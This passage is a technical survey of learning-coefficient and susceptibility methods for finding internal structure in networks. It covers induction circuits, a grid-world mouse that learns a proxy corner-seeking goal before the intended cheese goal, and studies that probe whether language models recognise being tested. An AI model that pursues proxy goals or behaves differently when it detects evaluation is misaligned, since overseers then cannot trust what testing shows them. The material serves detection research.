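Code was a good choice of data because the researchers already knew about induction and expected code to contain a lot of it. Most of the other datasets they tried revealed much less. They computed data-refined LLCs of the whole model on children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts from four fields, and text in three human languages. Apart from some differences around LM3, these curves looked like the original shifted up or down. Only programming languages substantially changed the curve's shape.

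A data set can also be too narrow, since a mechanism adds nothing to a coefficient computed on data where the model never uses it. An evaluator would need to think of moving the coin to distinguish the CoinRun agent's two possible goals. Text about the model itself is the natural choice for situational awareness, but nobody has tried it yet.

Changing the data also creates a technical problem. The definition requires that no nearby setting of the head does better on the chosen data, and a model trained on general text may not meet this requirement on code. If the loss on code slopes downward in some direction, the estimate falls, as it does at checkpoints that are not minima. A low coefficient on code could therefore mean that the head is poorly adjusted to code, even if it matters there. This might explain part of the drop in the multigram heads.

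Still, the hypothesis can be fairly vague. Wang and colleagues chose code to separate induction heads from multigram heads, and it also separated the induction heads from each other. Using the one-layer model required even less advance knowledge, since nobody had to list the sequences it could predict. Evaluators could similarly use as a reference an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model that lacks some ability. They could then look for heads whose coefficients diverge from those on ordinary text, though they would still have to work out what the divergence meant.

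Trying many data sets takes a lot of compute, because each one requires new random walks for every head. With four 200-step walks per head, a model with sixteen heads needs 12,800 steps for each checkpoint and data set, and a model with 1,000 heads would need 800,000.

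## Susceptibilities and how a component responds to new data

To calculate susceptibilities, researchers run random walks once, on the ordinary training data, and use the results to calculate how a component would respond to a small shift toward any other data, without running new walks for each data set. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for language models, and *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) set out its theory. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a weak magnetic field.

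### From a derivative to a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, such as computer code. Replacing a small fraction h of the training data with code gives

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

Next, choose a quantity φ that has a value at every parameter setting. For an attention head, Baker and colleagues use the rise in the overall loss, L(w) − L(w₀), when only that head's parameters move. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of φ over the local posterior, and ⟨φ⟩_h for the same average after the data have shifted. The susceptibility is

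χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of ⟨φ⟩_h with h, at h = 0)

This looks as if it requires sampling again on the shifted data, but a short derivation removes the need:

1. The loss is an average over data, so the loss on the mixture is L + hΔL, where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w) is the loss on the probe text minus the loss on ordinary text.
2. The posterior weight of each setting therefore gains a factor of exp(−nβhΔL), which is about 1 − nβhΔL when h is small.
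3. With the new weights, the weighted sum of φ changes from ⟨φ⟩ to ⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φΔL⟩, and the total weight changes from 1 to 1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩.
4. The new average is the ratio of the two. To first order in h, it is ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).
5. Subtracting ⟨φ⟩ and dividing by nβh gives

χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

All these averages are over the original posterior, so researchers only need to compute the loss on the probe text at settings the walk has already visited.

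Suppose a walk visits four settings:

| Setting | φ | ΔL | φ × ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0095 |

The covariance is 0.0095 − 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.002, so χ is −0.002. We can check this by shifting the data directly. With nβ = 30 and 1% probe text, the four weights become 0.970, 0.942, 0.914 and 0.887, and the average of φ falls from 0.03 to 0.0294. Dividing the change by nβh, which is 0.3, gives −0.00199.

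A negative susceptibility means that the changes to the head that are most damaging overall are even more damaging on the probe text. Baker and colleagues say such a head "expresses" the pattern in that text. If the order of the ΔL column were reversed, χ would be +0.002, and they would say the head "suppresses" the pattern.

Multiplying ⟨φ⟩ by nβ gives the head's refined LLC, so a susceptibility is closely related to how fast that LLC changes as the data shift. They differ because φ is still computed from the original loss. For example, if the loss is w² on ordinary text and 2w² on the probe, the LLC is 1/2 on both, but the susceptibility is −1/(2(nβ)²) because the loss is steeper on the probe.

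The formula also describes the local posterior, which training may not follow. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) instead measures what a network does when its training continues. It notes that work on susceptibilities does not examine whether the response would be reproducible across such continuations.

### The response matrix

The smallest possible probe is a single token y in its context x. Its per-token susceptibility is

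χ(x, y) = −Cov(φ, loss on y − L)

A head's susceptibility to a text is the average of these values over the text's tokens. A response matrix has one row per token and one column per head, so averaging the relevant rows gives every head's susceptibility to any text made up of those tokens.

Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that influence their neighbours, to illustrate how such a matrix can reveal hidden structure. They divided the grid into three regions, put a wall between two of them, and measured how six individual spins covaried with the total magnetization of each region. The covariances were 25 to 41 within a spin's own region and at most about 1 across the wall, so the layout could be inferred from the covariances alone. In a similar simulation with a small gap in the wall, a spin covaried more than 25 times as strongly with its own side as with the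 other at one temperature, but almost equally with both at another. The sampler's temperature could likewise affect which structures are visible in a neural network.

### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the three-million-parameter language model in which researchers had already identified the induction circuit. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, including code, legal opinions and scientific papers. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer's response matrix to find the directions in which its rows vary most.

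The first direction accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and was nearly the same for every head. Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets tended to have positive susceptibilities, while spaces and the beginnings of words had negative ones. Baker and colleagues think this is because the model has learned to divide text into words.

In both layers, the second direction gave positive weights to the heads of the induction circuit and negative weights to all the others. The circuit consists of two previous-token heads and a current-token head in the first layer, and two induction heads in the second. Heads chosen at random, with the same number from each layer, would match the circuit with probability 1/1,568. The second direction also picked out the circuit in the three other training runs. Among tokens, it separated repeated sequences from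 word endings, so the matrix linked the circuit to the repeated sequences it handles. The third direction was connected with bracket matching, but less clearly.

This is a strong result for a method that received no labels for the heads. But the second direction accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second layer. In a less familiar model, researchers might not know which of many small directions to investigate.

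The estimator itself may produce part of the large first direction. Baker and colleagues estimate ⟨φ⟩ and ⟨φΔL⟩ from a walk that moves only the head, but ⟨ΔL⟩ from a walk that moves the whole network. Their estimate is therefore equal to

χ = −Cov_head(φ, ΔL) + ⟨φ⟩_head × (⟨ΔL⟩_whole − ⟨ΔL⟩_head)

For a given token, ⟨ΔL⟩_whole is the same for every head. Suppose ⟨φ⟩ is 0.03 and a token's ΔL averages 0.5 nats higher in the whole-network walk than in the head's walk. The second term then adds 0.015, over seven times the covariance in the four-sample example. Word endings and repeated sequences are easy to predict, so their loss probably rises most when the whole network is disturbed. They would then have positive susceptibilities in every head, even if no head suppresses them. Computing the two terms separately would show how much each contributes.

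Susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in each token's loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information, but it also means ablation does not confirm the susceptibilities of individual tokens. Some individual cases are convincing. For one head, the token "to" had positive susceptibilities as an ordinary word in scientific papers, but negative ones in the typesetting command for an arrow.

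*Patterning* (2026) uses the matrix in the other direction, changing the training weight of particular tokens to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the idea to removing biases from reward models.

### A map of tokens during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the response matrix of the same small model through training. Each of 260,000 tokens has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The paper plots the tokens in two dimensions using UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep near neighbours close together, and colours them by type, such as numbers, word endings or repeated sequences.

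The finished map is long and thin, and the researchers call it a "rainbow serpent". Its length follows the first principal direction, so a token's position along the body depends mainly on its average susceptibility across heads. At step 900 the colours were mostly mixed. By step 17,500, when the induction heads had formed, the colours lay in layers, with repeated sequences along the "belly" and word endings along the "back". The body had also thickened. Among repeated sequences, the second principal direction's share of the variance rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500.

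The average susceptibility to repeated sequences started to rise around step 2,000 and rose quickly from just before step 10,000. The earlier rise is more interesting for detection because it started at about the time the heads that later formed the circuit began to connect, a change that the whole-model LLC had not shown separately. However, the researchers knew which tokens to average, so a fair test would check whether this curve changes before the ordinary loss on the same tokens does.

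The map also showed a structure nobody had been looking for, a group of space and newline tokens that stuck out from the body. The researchers call it the "spacing fin". Its tokens followed other spaces, and those farther out generally had more spaces before them, sometimes hundreds. The researchers infer that the model has a mechanism for counting spaces, probably spread over many heads, but they can't fully explain how it works.

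UMAP can create misleading shapes because it does not preserve large distances and tends to spread points evenly even when the original data are clumped. The researchers redrew the map with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. But the fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal directions. They conclude that the relevant differences lie in the fourth or later directions, each of which accounts for about 0.3% of the variance or less.

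The susceptibilities themselves are better evidence that the fin is real, because they changed steadily with the number of preceding spaces when the researchers averaged them without UMAP. The maps of all four training runs also had a fin and a very similar overall layout. In two runs the fin separated from the body and later rejoined it, but in the other two it never separated, so the separation is not a reliable marker of a stage. The tokenizer often represents spaces as separate tokens, which may make the fin more prominent than it would be in other models.

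The spacing fin is the best example so far of these methods finding unexpected structure. It is also an easy case, because spaces are very common, especially in code.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters, and replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens and subtracted each token's average across components, which removes most of the shared first direction. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, and the algorithm searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

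The analysis produced 510 clusters. The asterisk fell into different clusters when it meant multiplication and when it marked italics. Different words could also share a cluster, as "will", "must", "should" and "would" did when they followed a subject. Most of the examples concern grammar, formatting, code or mathematical notation.

Gordon and colleagues made several checks:

- They examined 30 random clusters and found that, in most of them, a single theme described over 90% of the tokens.
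- They compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders trained on a larger Pythia model. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature, meaning one that was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens. This is a fairly lenient test, because there were about 98,000 features to choose from, and a cluster built around one token can match a feature that simply detects that token.
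- They repeated the analysis with plain random noise around the checkpoint, ignoring the loss. This gave 288 clusters, which were smaller on average, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks.
- They tested whether the clusters held together in five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They did, while random groups of tokens did not.

The comparison with plain noise matters most because it tests whether the shape of the loss contributes anything. It evidently does, although noise alone recovered more than half as many clusters. The sampler settings may explain why the difference wasn't larger. With nβ = 3 and a localization strength γ of 300, the localizing spring provides 98% of the confinement in a direction where the loss is w². The loss would have to be about 50 times steeper for the two to contribute equally.

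Clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder in larger models and that responses to many more patterns blur together. Either problem would make it harder to find a rare pattern such as self-knowledge.

### An untried test for self-knowledge

Gordon and colleagues describe the training data as a combination of patterns, and a token's susceptibility as a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns. They expect the response to a pattern to stay close to zero until the model develops structure for it, and then to grow. Text that requires self-knowledge could therefore be used as a probe to detect when self-knowledge forms. These three experiments used only general text collections and code as probes, so the experiment described next is a proposal.

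Small models probably have little situational awareness, so researchers would first have to train it into them. Starting at a known step, they would add training documents in which the model correctly answers questions about what it is and how its developers train and test it. Control runs would use the same documents, rewritten to be about another AI system. A valid detector should respond in the first group of runs but not in the controls.

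The probe would be a set of questions about the model, measured only at the token that decides the answer. Each question needs a control that asks the same thing about another AI system, with the same format and length, similar answer tokens and a similar loss. Formatting matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues investigated why one head responded unusually to code and traced about a third of the difference between it and another head to single spaces.

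Researchers could probe for awareness of being tested by showing a model transcripts of tests and of real use in identical formats and asking which are tests. The control would be an equally difficult question about the same transcripts, such as whether the user is a beginner.

The usual choice of φ, the overall loss, would make rare knowledge almost invisible. Suppose again that self-knowledge affects one token in 10,000, and that disturbing a head makes the loss on questions about the model vary with a variance of 1. If the parameters involved do nothing else, this adds only 0.0001 to the covariance with the overall loss, a twentieth of the covariance in the four-sample example. But φ can be any quantity. Researchers could use the loss on one set of questions about the model, A, and probe with a differently worded set about different facts, B. For each head and checkpoint, they would compute

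score = correlation(loss on A, loss on B) − correlation(loss on A, loss on the controls for B)

A high score would mean that disturbing the head makes answers about the model change together, more than its effect on similar questions would explain. The score should be lower if those answers come from separately memorized sentences than if they rely on shared knowledge. Elliott and Murfet note that the usual estimates leave each component's overall scale undetermined. Using correlations from a single walk avoids this problem.

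The result would count as detection if it met four conditions, fixed in advance:

1. The score stays near zero before the planted documents appear and rises afterwards, in several training runs but in none of the control runs.
2. The rise persists with questions in new wording.
3. The model begins to answer such questions correctly at around the same time or later.
4. Ablating the heads with the highest scores harms answers about the model more than answers to the control questions.

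If the score doesn't rise before the model's loss on the questions falls, the method still shows where the knowledge is but gives no early warning.

The threshold would have to be strict, because 384 heads and 30 checkpoints give 11,520 scores, and about 31 of those would, by chance, differ from zero by at least three standard errors. At 4.5 standard errors, the expected number is below 0.1. Detecting a score of 0.2 at that level takes roughly 1,000 independent draws from each walk, while Gordon and colleagues used 400 partly correlated draws. Adding more questions would not help, because they all share the same walks.

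Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to compute susceptibilities for all 384 heads of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at one checkpoint. At that rate, 30 checkpoints would cost about $150,000, not counting the extra draws. If a model picks up self-knowledge from ordinary training data, researchers also don't know at which step the score should rise, so they would have to estimate that step from behavioural tests at each checkpoint.

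## A grid-world agent that seeks a corner before it seeks the goal

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC) of an agent that learns by reward. Unlike the networks in the experiments so far, this agent could pursue the wrong goal. It is a mouse in a small grid that has to reach a piece of cheese. Partway through training, it heads for one corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, and later it heads for the cheese.

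### When two goals earn the same reward

The grid simplifies an environment from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each possible layout a level. A proxy goal favours nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels, but very different behaviour in some new ones. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. If the proxy goal is "go to the corner" and the intended goal is "go to the cheese", a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing.

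A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out the proxy goal. Suppose returns (an agent's total reward in an episode) lie between 0 and 1, and training ends with an average return within ε of the best possible. If at most a fraction ε of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that fully pursues the proxy goal can still meet this standard, because failing on all those levels lowers its average return by at most ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In practice, training does find such policies. After Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to that corner.

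As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an adversary that chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps placing the cheese away from the corner. In theory, this guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as possible on any mix of levels. In their experiments, it made goal misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it. The method requires that developers can train on levels that distinguish the two goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels. A detector based on geometry would be most useful when nobody has thought of such levels.

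### From loss to regret

If the mouse reaches the cheese after T steps, its return is d^(T−1), where d is the discount rate. With d = 0.98, arriving after 10 steps earns 0.83 and arriving after 20 earns 0.68. The regret of a parameter setting w is its shortfall from the best achievable average return:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Regret then takes the place of loss both in the definition of the LLC and in its estimator.

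The theory needs an adjustment because an agent's actions affect the data it sees. Elliott and colleagues weight each recorded trajectory by its probability under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities cancel out, leaving only those of the actions. For example, if a trajectory has two moves, and the policy that produced it gave each a probability of 0.5 while the policy being evaluated gives each 0.8, the trajectory gets a weight of 0.64/0.25 = 2.56.

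With this change, they prove that the free energy formula also holds for agents, with regret in place of loss and n counting trajectories.

The theorem's main condition is that, for policies close to optimal, no trajectory has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. Chance can violate this condition. For example, if a coin flip gives a return of 1 or 0, the best expected return is 1/2, and half the trajectories exceed it. The condition holds if every action has only one possible result (deterministic transitions) and the network can represent an optimal policy. A language model writing an answer on its own has deterministic transitions, since each token it chooses is appended to the text, but responses from users or outside tools can break the condition. At local minima that are not optimal, the theorem also limits how noisy the sampled differences in regret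 can be.

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the network in the experiment. It requires the policy to be an analytic function of the parameters, a strong form of smoothness, but the network uses ReLUs, which have a kink at zero.

### The grid and the phases

The mouse moves in an 11-by-11 grid surrounded by a wall. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers can calculate the regret exactly. In a fraction α of episodes, the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner. The network receives the whole grid as input, and training makes actions more likely when they are followed by higher return.

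In most runs the policy stayed near one pattern for a long time, then changed quickly to another. Elliott and colleagues call these patterns phases. They trained 25 networks with α = 0.6 and d = 0.98, chosen because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. They detected all three main phases in 23 of the runs.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 29.5 | 6.4 |
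| 2b | Take a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 125.5 | 46.5 |
| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 328.3 | 84.7 |

The paper labels the spreads as variances, but they look like standard deviations. If they are, and if the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen estimate from phase 3 exceeds a randomly chosen one from phase 2b about 98% of the time.

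The phase 2b policy does poorly in training. When the cheese is placed at random, the mouse reaches it only if it is neither below nor to the right of the mouse, which is true of 29% of placements. With α = 0.6, the mouse therefore misses the cheese in about 42% of training episodes. The two goals earn different rewards in these runs, and training eventually selects the one that earns more.

The researchers also trained networks at other combinations of α and d. With d = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, the networks went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With d = 0.98 and α = 0.7, some did. A high discount rate makes delay cheap, so there is less to gain from taking a direct path to the corner. Where phase 2b did occur, a simple formula predicted the update at which it began, with errors of at most 9.1%:

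update ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − d)

For the main setting, this gives about update 990 of 8,138. The timing is predictable for one environment, but an agent can learn to seek the cheese without first seeking the corner, so there may be no intermediate phase to serve as a warning.

### What the LLC added

Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from behaviour, without using the LLC. They wrote down the action probabilities that each phase allows, and assigned a checkpoint to a phase if the distance between its policy and those probabilities was within 15% of the maximum possible. The interval between phases 2b and 3 changed by at most about 25% for thresholds from 8% to 16%. Unlike the LLC, this method requires someone to describe the policies in advance.

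The regret curve doesn't require a list either. Regret fell sharply at each transition as the LLC rose, so the ordinary training return would have shown when the policy changed. The regret curve also takes much less compute than the LLC, which took about five GPU hours to estimate at one checkpoint, compared with about three for the entire training run.

The LLC could still be worth measuring if it reveals something that regret does not. The researchers tested whether the LLC is just a linear function of regret by comparing its rate of change between phases 1 and 2b with that between phases 2b and 3. The rates differed (p = 0.0001), so the relationship is not linear. This is weak evidence that the LLC adds information, because a curved function of regret would also pass the test. The norm of the weights, another simple candidate, rose steadily and did not show the steps.

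Changes within the phases provide better evidence. In the second half of phases 2b and 3, the LLC gradually fell although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The LLC fell similarly in the list-sorting and grokking networks. If Elliott and colleagues are right, the LLC can detect internal reorganization that someone watching the mouse would miss, but the mouse's goal does not change during this reorganization.

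The estimator could cause part of the fall in phase 2b. Applying the earlier formula for the effect of a slope, with nβ = 1,000 and a localization strength of 200, gives

change in the estimate = −5,000 s²

where s is the slope of the regret. A slope of only 0.1 would therefore lower the estimate by 50. If the regret landscape gets steeper as the next transition approaches, the estimate will fall even if the network is not getting simpler. Slopes could also lower the estimates for phases 1 and 2b as a whole, because neither is clearly a local minimum. In phase 1, for example, the mouse would do better by moving left more often when the cheese is directly to its left. This explanation does not work for phase 3, where the policy is close to optimal and there is little regret left to remove.

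### If the cheese never leaves the corner

When α is zero, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn exactly the same reward in training. A measurement on the training data might still tell them apart, depending on what it measures.

Suppose a network scores each move by a × p + b × q, where p is 1 if the move leads toward the corner and q is 1 if it leads toward the cheese. In training, p and q are always equal, so the loss depends only on a + b, say as (a + b − 1)². A corner-seeker has a = 1 and b = 0, while a cheese-seeker has a = 0 and b = 1. The loss has the same shape around both settings, so both have an LLC of 1/2. Their refined LLCs, which are calculated by varying only some of the parameters, are also the same. No measurement that uses only the training loss near the two settings can distinguish them.

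Ablation could distinguish the corner-seeker from the cheese-seeker, even on the training data. Setting b to zero has no effect on the corner-seeker but raises the cheese-seeker's loss from 0 to 1. However, researchers can run this test only if they already know which part of the network reads the position of the cheese.

Real networks are unlikely to be this symmetrical. A cheese-seeking network relies on weights that locate the cheese, and disturbing them could change its moves even when the cheese is in the corner. A corner-seeking network may rely on fewer weights, which would make its LLC on the same levels lower. But the parts of a cheese-seeking network that move the mouse right or down would add little or nothing to its LLC, because the mouse never needs those moves when the cheese is in the top-left corner.

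Elliott and colleagues took networks trained with the cheese in varying places and estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret. The estimate often spiked or changed slope at the transition between the two phases. The experiment had its own section in the first version of the paper, from January 2026. There, the estimates for 23 networks trained at α = 0.68 and d = 0.975 averaged 102.5 in phase 2b and 245.7 in phase 3, with spreads of 34.1 and 149.2. In the current version, they report the experiment in an appendix and note that the estimates vary much more, both within and between runs, than those on the full training distribution.

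If the spreads are standard deviations, a randomly chosen phase 3 estimate exceeds a randomly chosen phase 2b estimate about 83% of the time. This is the most promising result here for detecting goals, because regret on those levels does not separate the phases, but it is far from a usable test. The cheese-seeking checkpoints always come later in training, so some of the difference could be due to longer training rather than a new goal. Since every network had seen the cheese elsewhere in training, the experiment also does not show what happens when α is zero throughout.

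For a fairer test, researchers could train some networks with the cheese always in the corner and others with the cheese moving, until both groups had trained for the same length of time and did equally well on corner levels. They could then use half of the networks to choose an LLC threshold and try to sort the other half with it. Even if that worked, the threshold would come from networks whose goals the researchers already knew. A developer with one network and no examples of the alternative would not know whether its LLC was high or low.

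A network may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. In some new mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. One LLC for the whole network cannot show how the network divides its behaviour between these two goals.

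### A new goal or a more detailed policy

Cheese-seeking has a higher LLC than corner-seeking in this grid, but the LLC could reflect only how many details of the situation the policy takes into account. The transition from phase 1 to phase 2b supports this explanation. In both phases the mouse ends up in the top-left corner unless it meets the cheese on the way. The main changes are how directly it gets there and whether it collects cheese that lies along the route. Yet the LLC more than quadruples, a larger relative increase than when the mouse begins to seek the cheese everywhere. Treating every large rise in the LLC as a sign of a new goal would therefore probably be a mistake in this case.

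The mouse may not have the wrong goal in phase 2b. It never moves right or down, possibly because it never learned to, whereas the CoinRun agent clearly had the skills to collect the coin. A mouse that wanted the cheese but could move only up and left would also pass through the cheese whenever it could reach it. The experiment would be more informative about goals if the mouse first learned to reach marked cells anywhere in the grid, and only then learned to prefer the corner or the cheese.

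If developers instead wanted the mouse to go to the corner, and the cheese was there in most training episodes, cheese-seeking would be the unintended goal but would still have the higher LLC. A high LLC therefore doesn't indicate alignment or misalignment.

The policy also doesn't fix the size of the estimate. Phase 3 had a mean LLC of 561.5 on the training distribution in the January version and 328.3 in the current version. The two versions used different values of α and d, but all values strictly between 0 and 1 give the same optimal policies. The gap probably comes from differences in the estimator's settings or in how the networks represented the policy.

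### The alignment argument

In Elliott and colleagues' view, an early policy can be a qualitatively different solution from the intended one that persists because it is simpler. They contrast this with what they consider the standard view, that training refines and adds to earlier policies, so an agent whose training stops early is a less finished version of the intended one. A Bayesian learner follows the same switching rule as for loss, keeping the simpler, misaligned policy until n / log n reaches the increase in λ divided by the decrease in regret.

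They suggest that goal misgeneralization is arguably an example. They extend the argument to two cases they did not test: reward models that learn "longer answers are better" instead of judging quality, and agents that acquire resources in every environment because this is simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each.

The paper's measurements allow a rough check of whether the argument applies to the mouse. At α = 0.6, missing the cheese in 42% of episodes lowers phase 2b's average return by about 0.37 compared with phase 3, and the two phases differ in LLC by 203. The Bayesian learner would then switch to cheese-seeking when n / log n reaches about 550, which is roughly 4,600 trajectories. Each training update uses 9,600 trajectories. If every one counts as a sample, the posterior would favour cheese-seeking from the first update, yet the mouse only began its direct path to the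 corner around update 990. Something about gradient descent seems to have kept the mouse in the earlier phases, rather than a Bayesian preference for simplicity.

A complete run has about 78 million trajectories. By the same calculation, the posterior with that many samples would still favour corner-seeking only if the cheese were placed at random in fewer than about one episode in 13,000. These figures could be off by a large factor, because the estimated LLCs may be far from the true values and the relationship between n and the length of a training run is unknown. But they suggest that the simplicity argument applies mainly to goals that produce the same behaviour in almost every training episode.

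### Looking inside the agent

The link between the Bayesian posterior and gradient descent is the main problem that Elliott and colleagues leave open, and they also want to extend the theorem to environments with random transitions. They propose several experiments:

- Put the mouse in mazes and estimate the LLC on kinds of levels that training never included, to see whether it reveals changes in how the agent generalizes.
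- Use susceptibilities to work out how to change the starting positions in training so that a preferred kind of agent develops.
- Apply these methods to language models trained by reinforcement learning.
- Estimate refined LLCs for single layers of the agent's network, to look for structure that the policy does not reveal.

Refined LLCs are the most relevant to goals because they could help locate the computation that reads the cheese's position. Researchers could then alter that computation and see whether a mouse that can move in all four directions goes somewhere else. If the coefficient for the layer containing that computation also rose before the mouse began to seek the cheese, researchers could use it as a warning. Neither the regret nor the whole-network LLC has been shown to provide one. At current speeds, measuring 10 layers separately at 100 checkpoints would take around 5,000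 GPU hours for a network that trains in three hours.

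## When self-knowledge and misaligned behaviour appear in language models

Elliott and colleagues could tell when the mouse's goal changed because they could calculate its policy for every position in the grid. Nobody can do that for a language model. To check whether a learning coefficient marks the onset of self-knowledge, researchers must instead date that onset by testing saved checkpoints. Such tests exist for a few relevant abilities, and none relies on singular learning theory.

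### Speaking as an AI

Developers first train a base model to predict text (pretraining), then turn it into an assistant (post-training). Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate curated dialogues, and continues with preference optimization, which trains it to give the kinds of answers people prefer.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tested Pythia-410M at 34 pretraining checkpoints and OLMo 2 1B at 32, then tested OLMo 2 again after each stage of post-training, using the same forty items throughout. Only 62 of Pythia's 42,500 continuations contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and all 62 looked accidental.

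OLMo 2 was trained on more recent text, including chatbot transcripts. Its samples contained no such claims after one billion tokens of training but did by 147 billion. From then until the end of pretraining, at four trillion tokens, the number of claims stayed between 6 and 45 per 1,250 samples. These claims were mostly fiction, since 74% of them came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot.

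The gap between one billion and 147 billion tokens is too wide to test a geometric marker. Hoogland and colleagues located their stages on a logarithmic scale of training time. On that scale, the gap covers 60% of the run from one billion to four trillion tokens, so a stage boundary placed at random would fall inside it more often than not.

SFT had a much larger effect. The share of continuations in which the model spoke as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%, even though SFT used only about 0.65 billion tokens, a six-thousandth of the pretraining data. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in the fine-tuning data but only 0.28 times per billion in a close stand-in for the pretraining data. The base model didn't pick up chatbots' standard denials of feelings from the web, although Šekrst had expected it to.

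The change also depended on formatting. The share fell from 31.1% to 7.1% when Šekrst removed the chat template, which marks whose turn it is to speak. A refined LLC computed on plain text could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning added.

### Recognizing a test

Researchers often use a linear probe to check whether a model recognises tests. The probe is a direction in the network's activations along which two kinds of prompt differ. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found such a direction in Llama-3.3-70B. It separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.5 for guessing.

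*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* follows a similar probe through the training stages of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The researchers built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The base models already separated real users' messages from benchmark questions to some degree. The separation improved with SFT and then stayed about the same. The probe's direction turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one during SFT, but by less than 4 degrees in later stages.

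The researchers also had another language model check 3,000 answers from each version for any sign that the model that wrote them thought it was being tested. The table lists these results alongside Šekrst's.

| Training stage | OLMo 2 1B speaks as an AI | Olmo 3 7B shows signs of test awareness | Olmo 3 32B shows signs of test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 31.1% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
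| After preference optimization | 33.5% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final version | 33.8% | 3.2% | 6.1% |

A probe could distinguish tests from real use in the base models' activations before the models' answers showed much awareness of the difference. But real users' messages also differ from benchmark questions in style, and the probe may be detecting that instead. Comparing it with random directions does not rule this out. The study also begins with finished base models, so it doesn't show when in pretraining the distinction formed.

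Testing more checkpoints might not reveal a single moment of onset. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that Apertus, a family of open models, alternates during pretraining between treating facts about a persona as disconnected and combining them into a coherent character. Scores on ten common data sets remained stable throughout. Olmo 3 32B also generalized worse after 4.9 trillion tokens than after 4.5 trillion. A model that first passes a test of self-knowledge at one checkpoint may therefore fail it at later ones.

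### Larger models are not always more aware

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found no consistent trend between model size and awareness of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a power law across several model families, but Manek tested more sizes within each family. A predictable trend would let researchers study the onset of this awareness in small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

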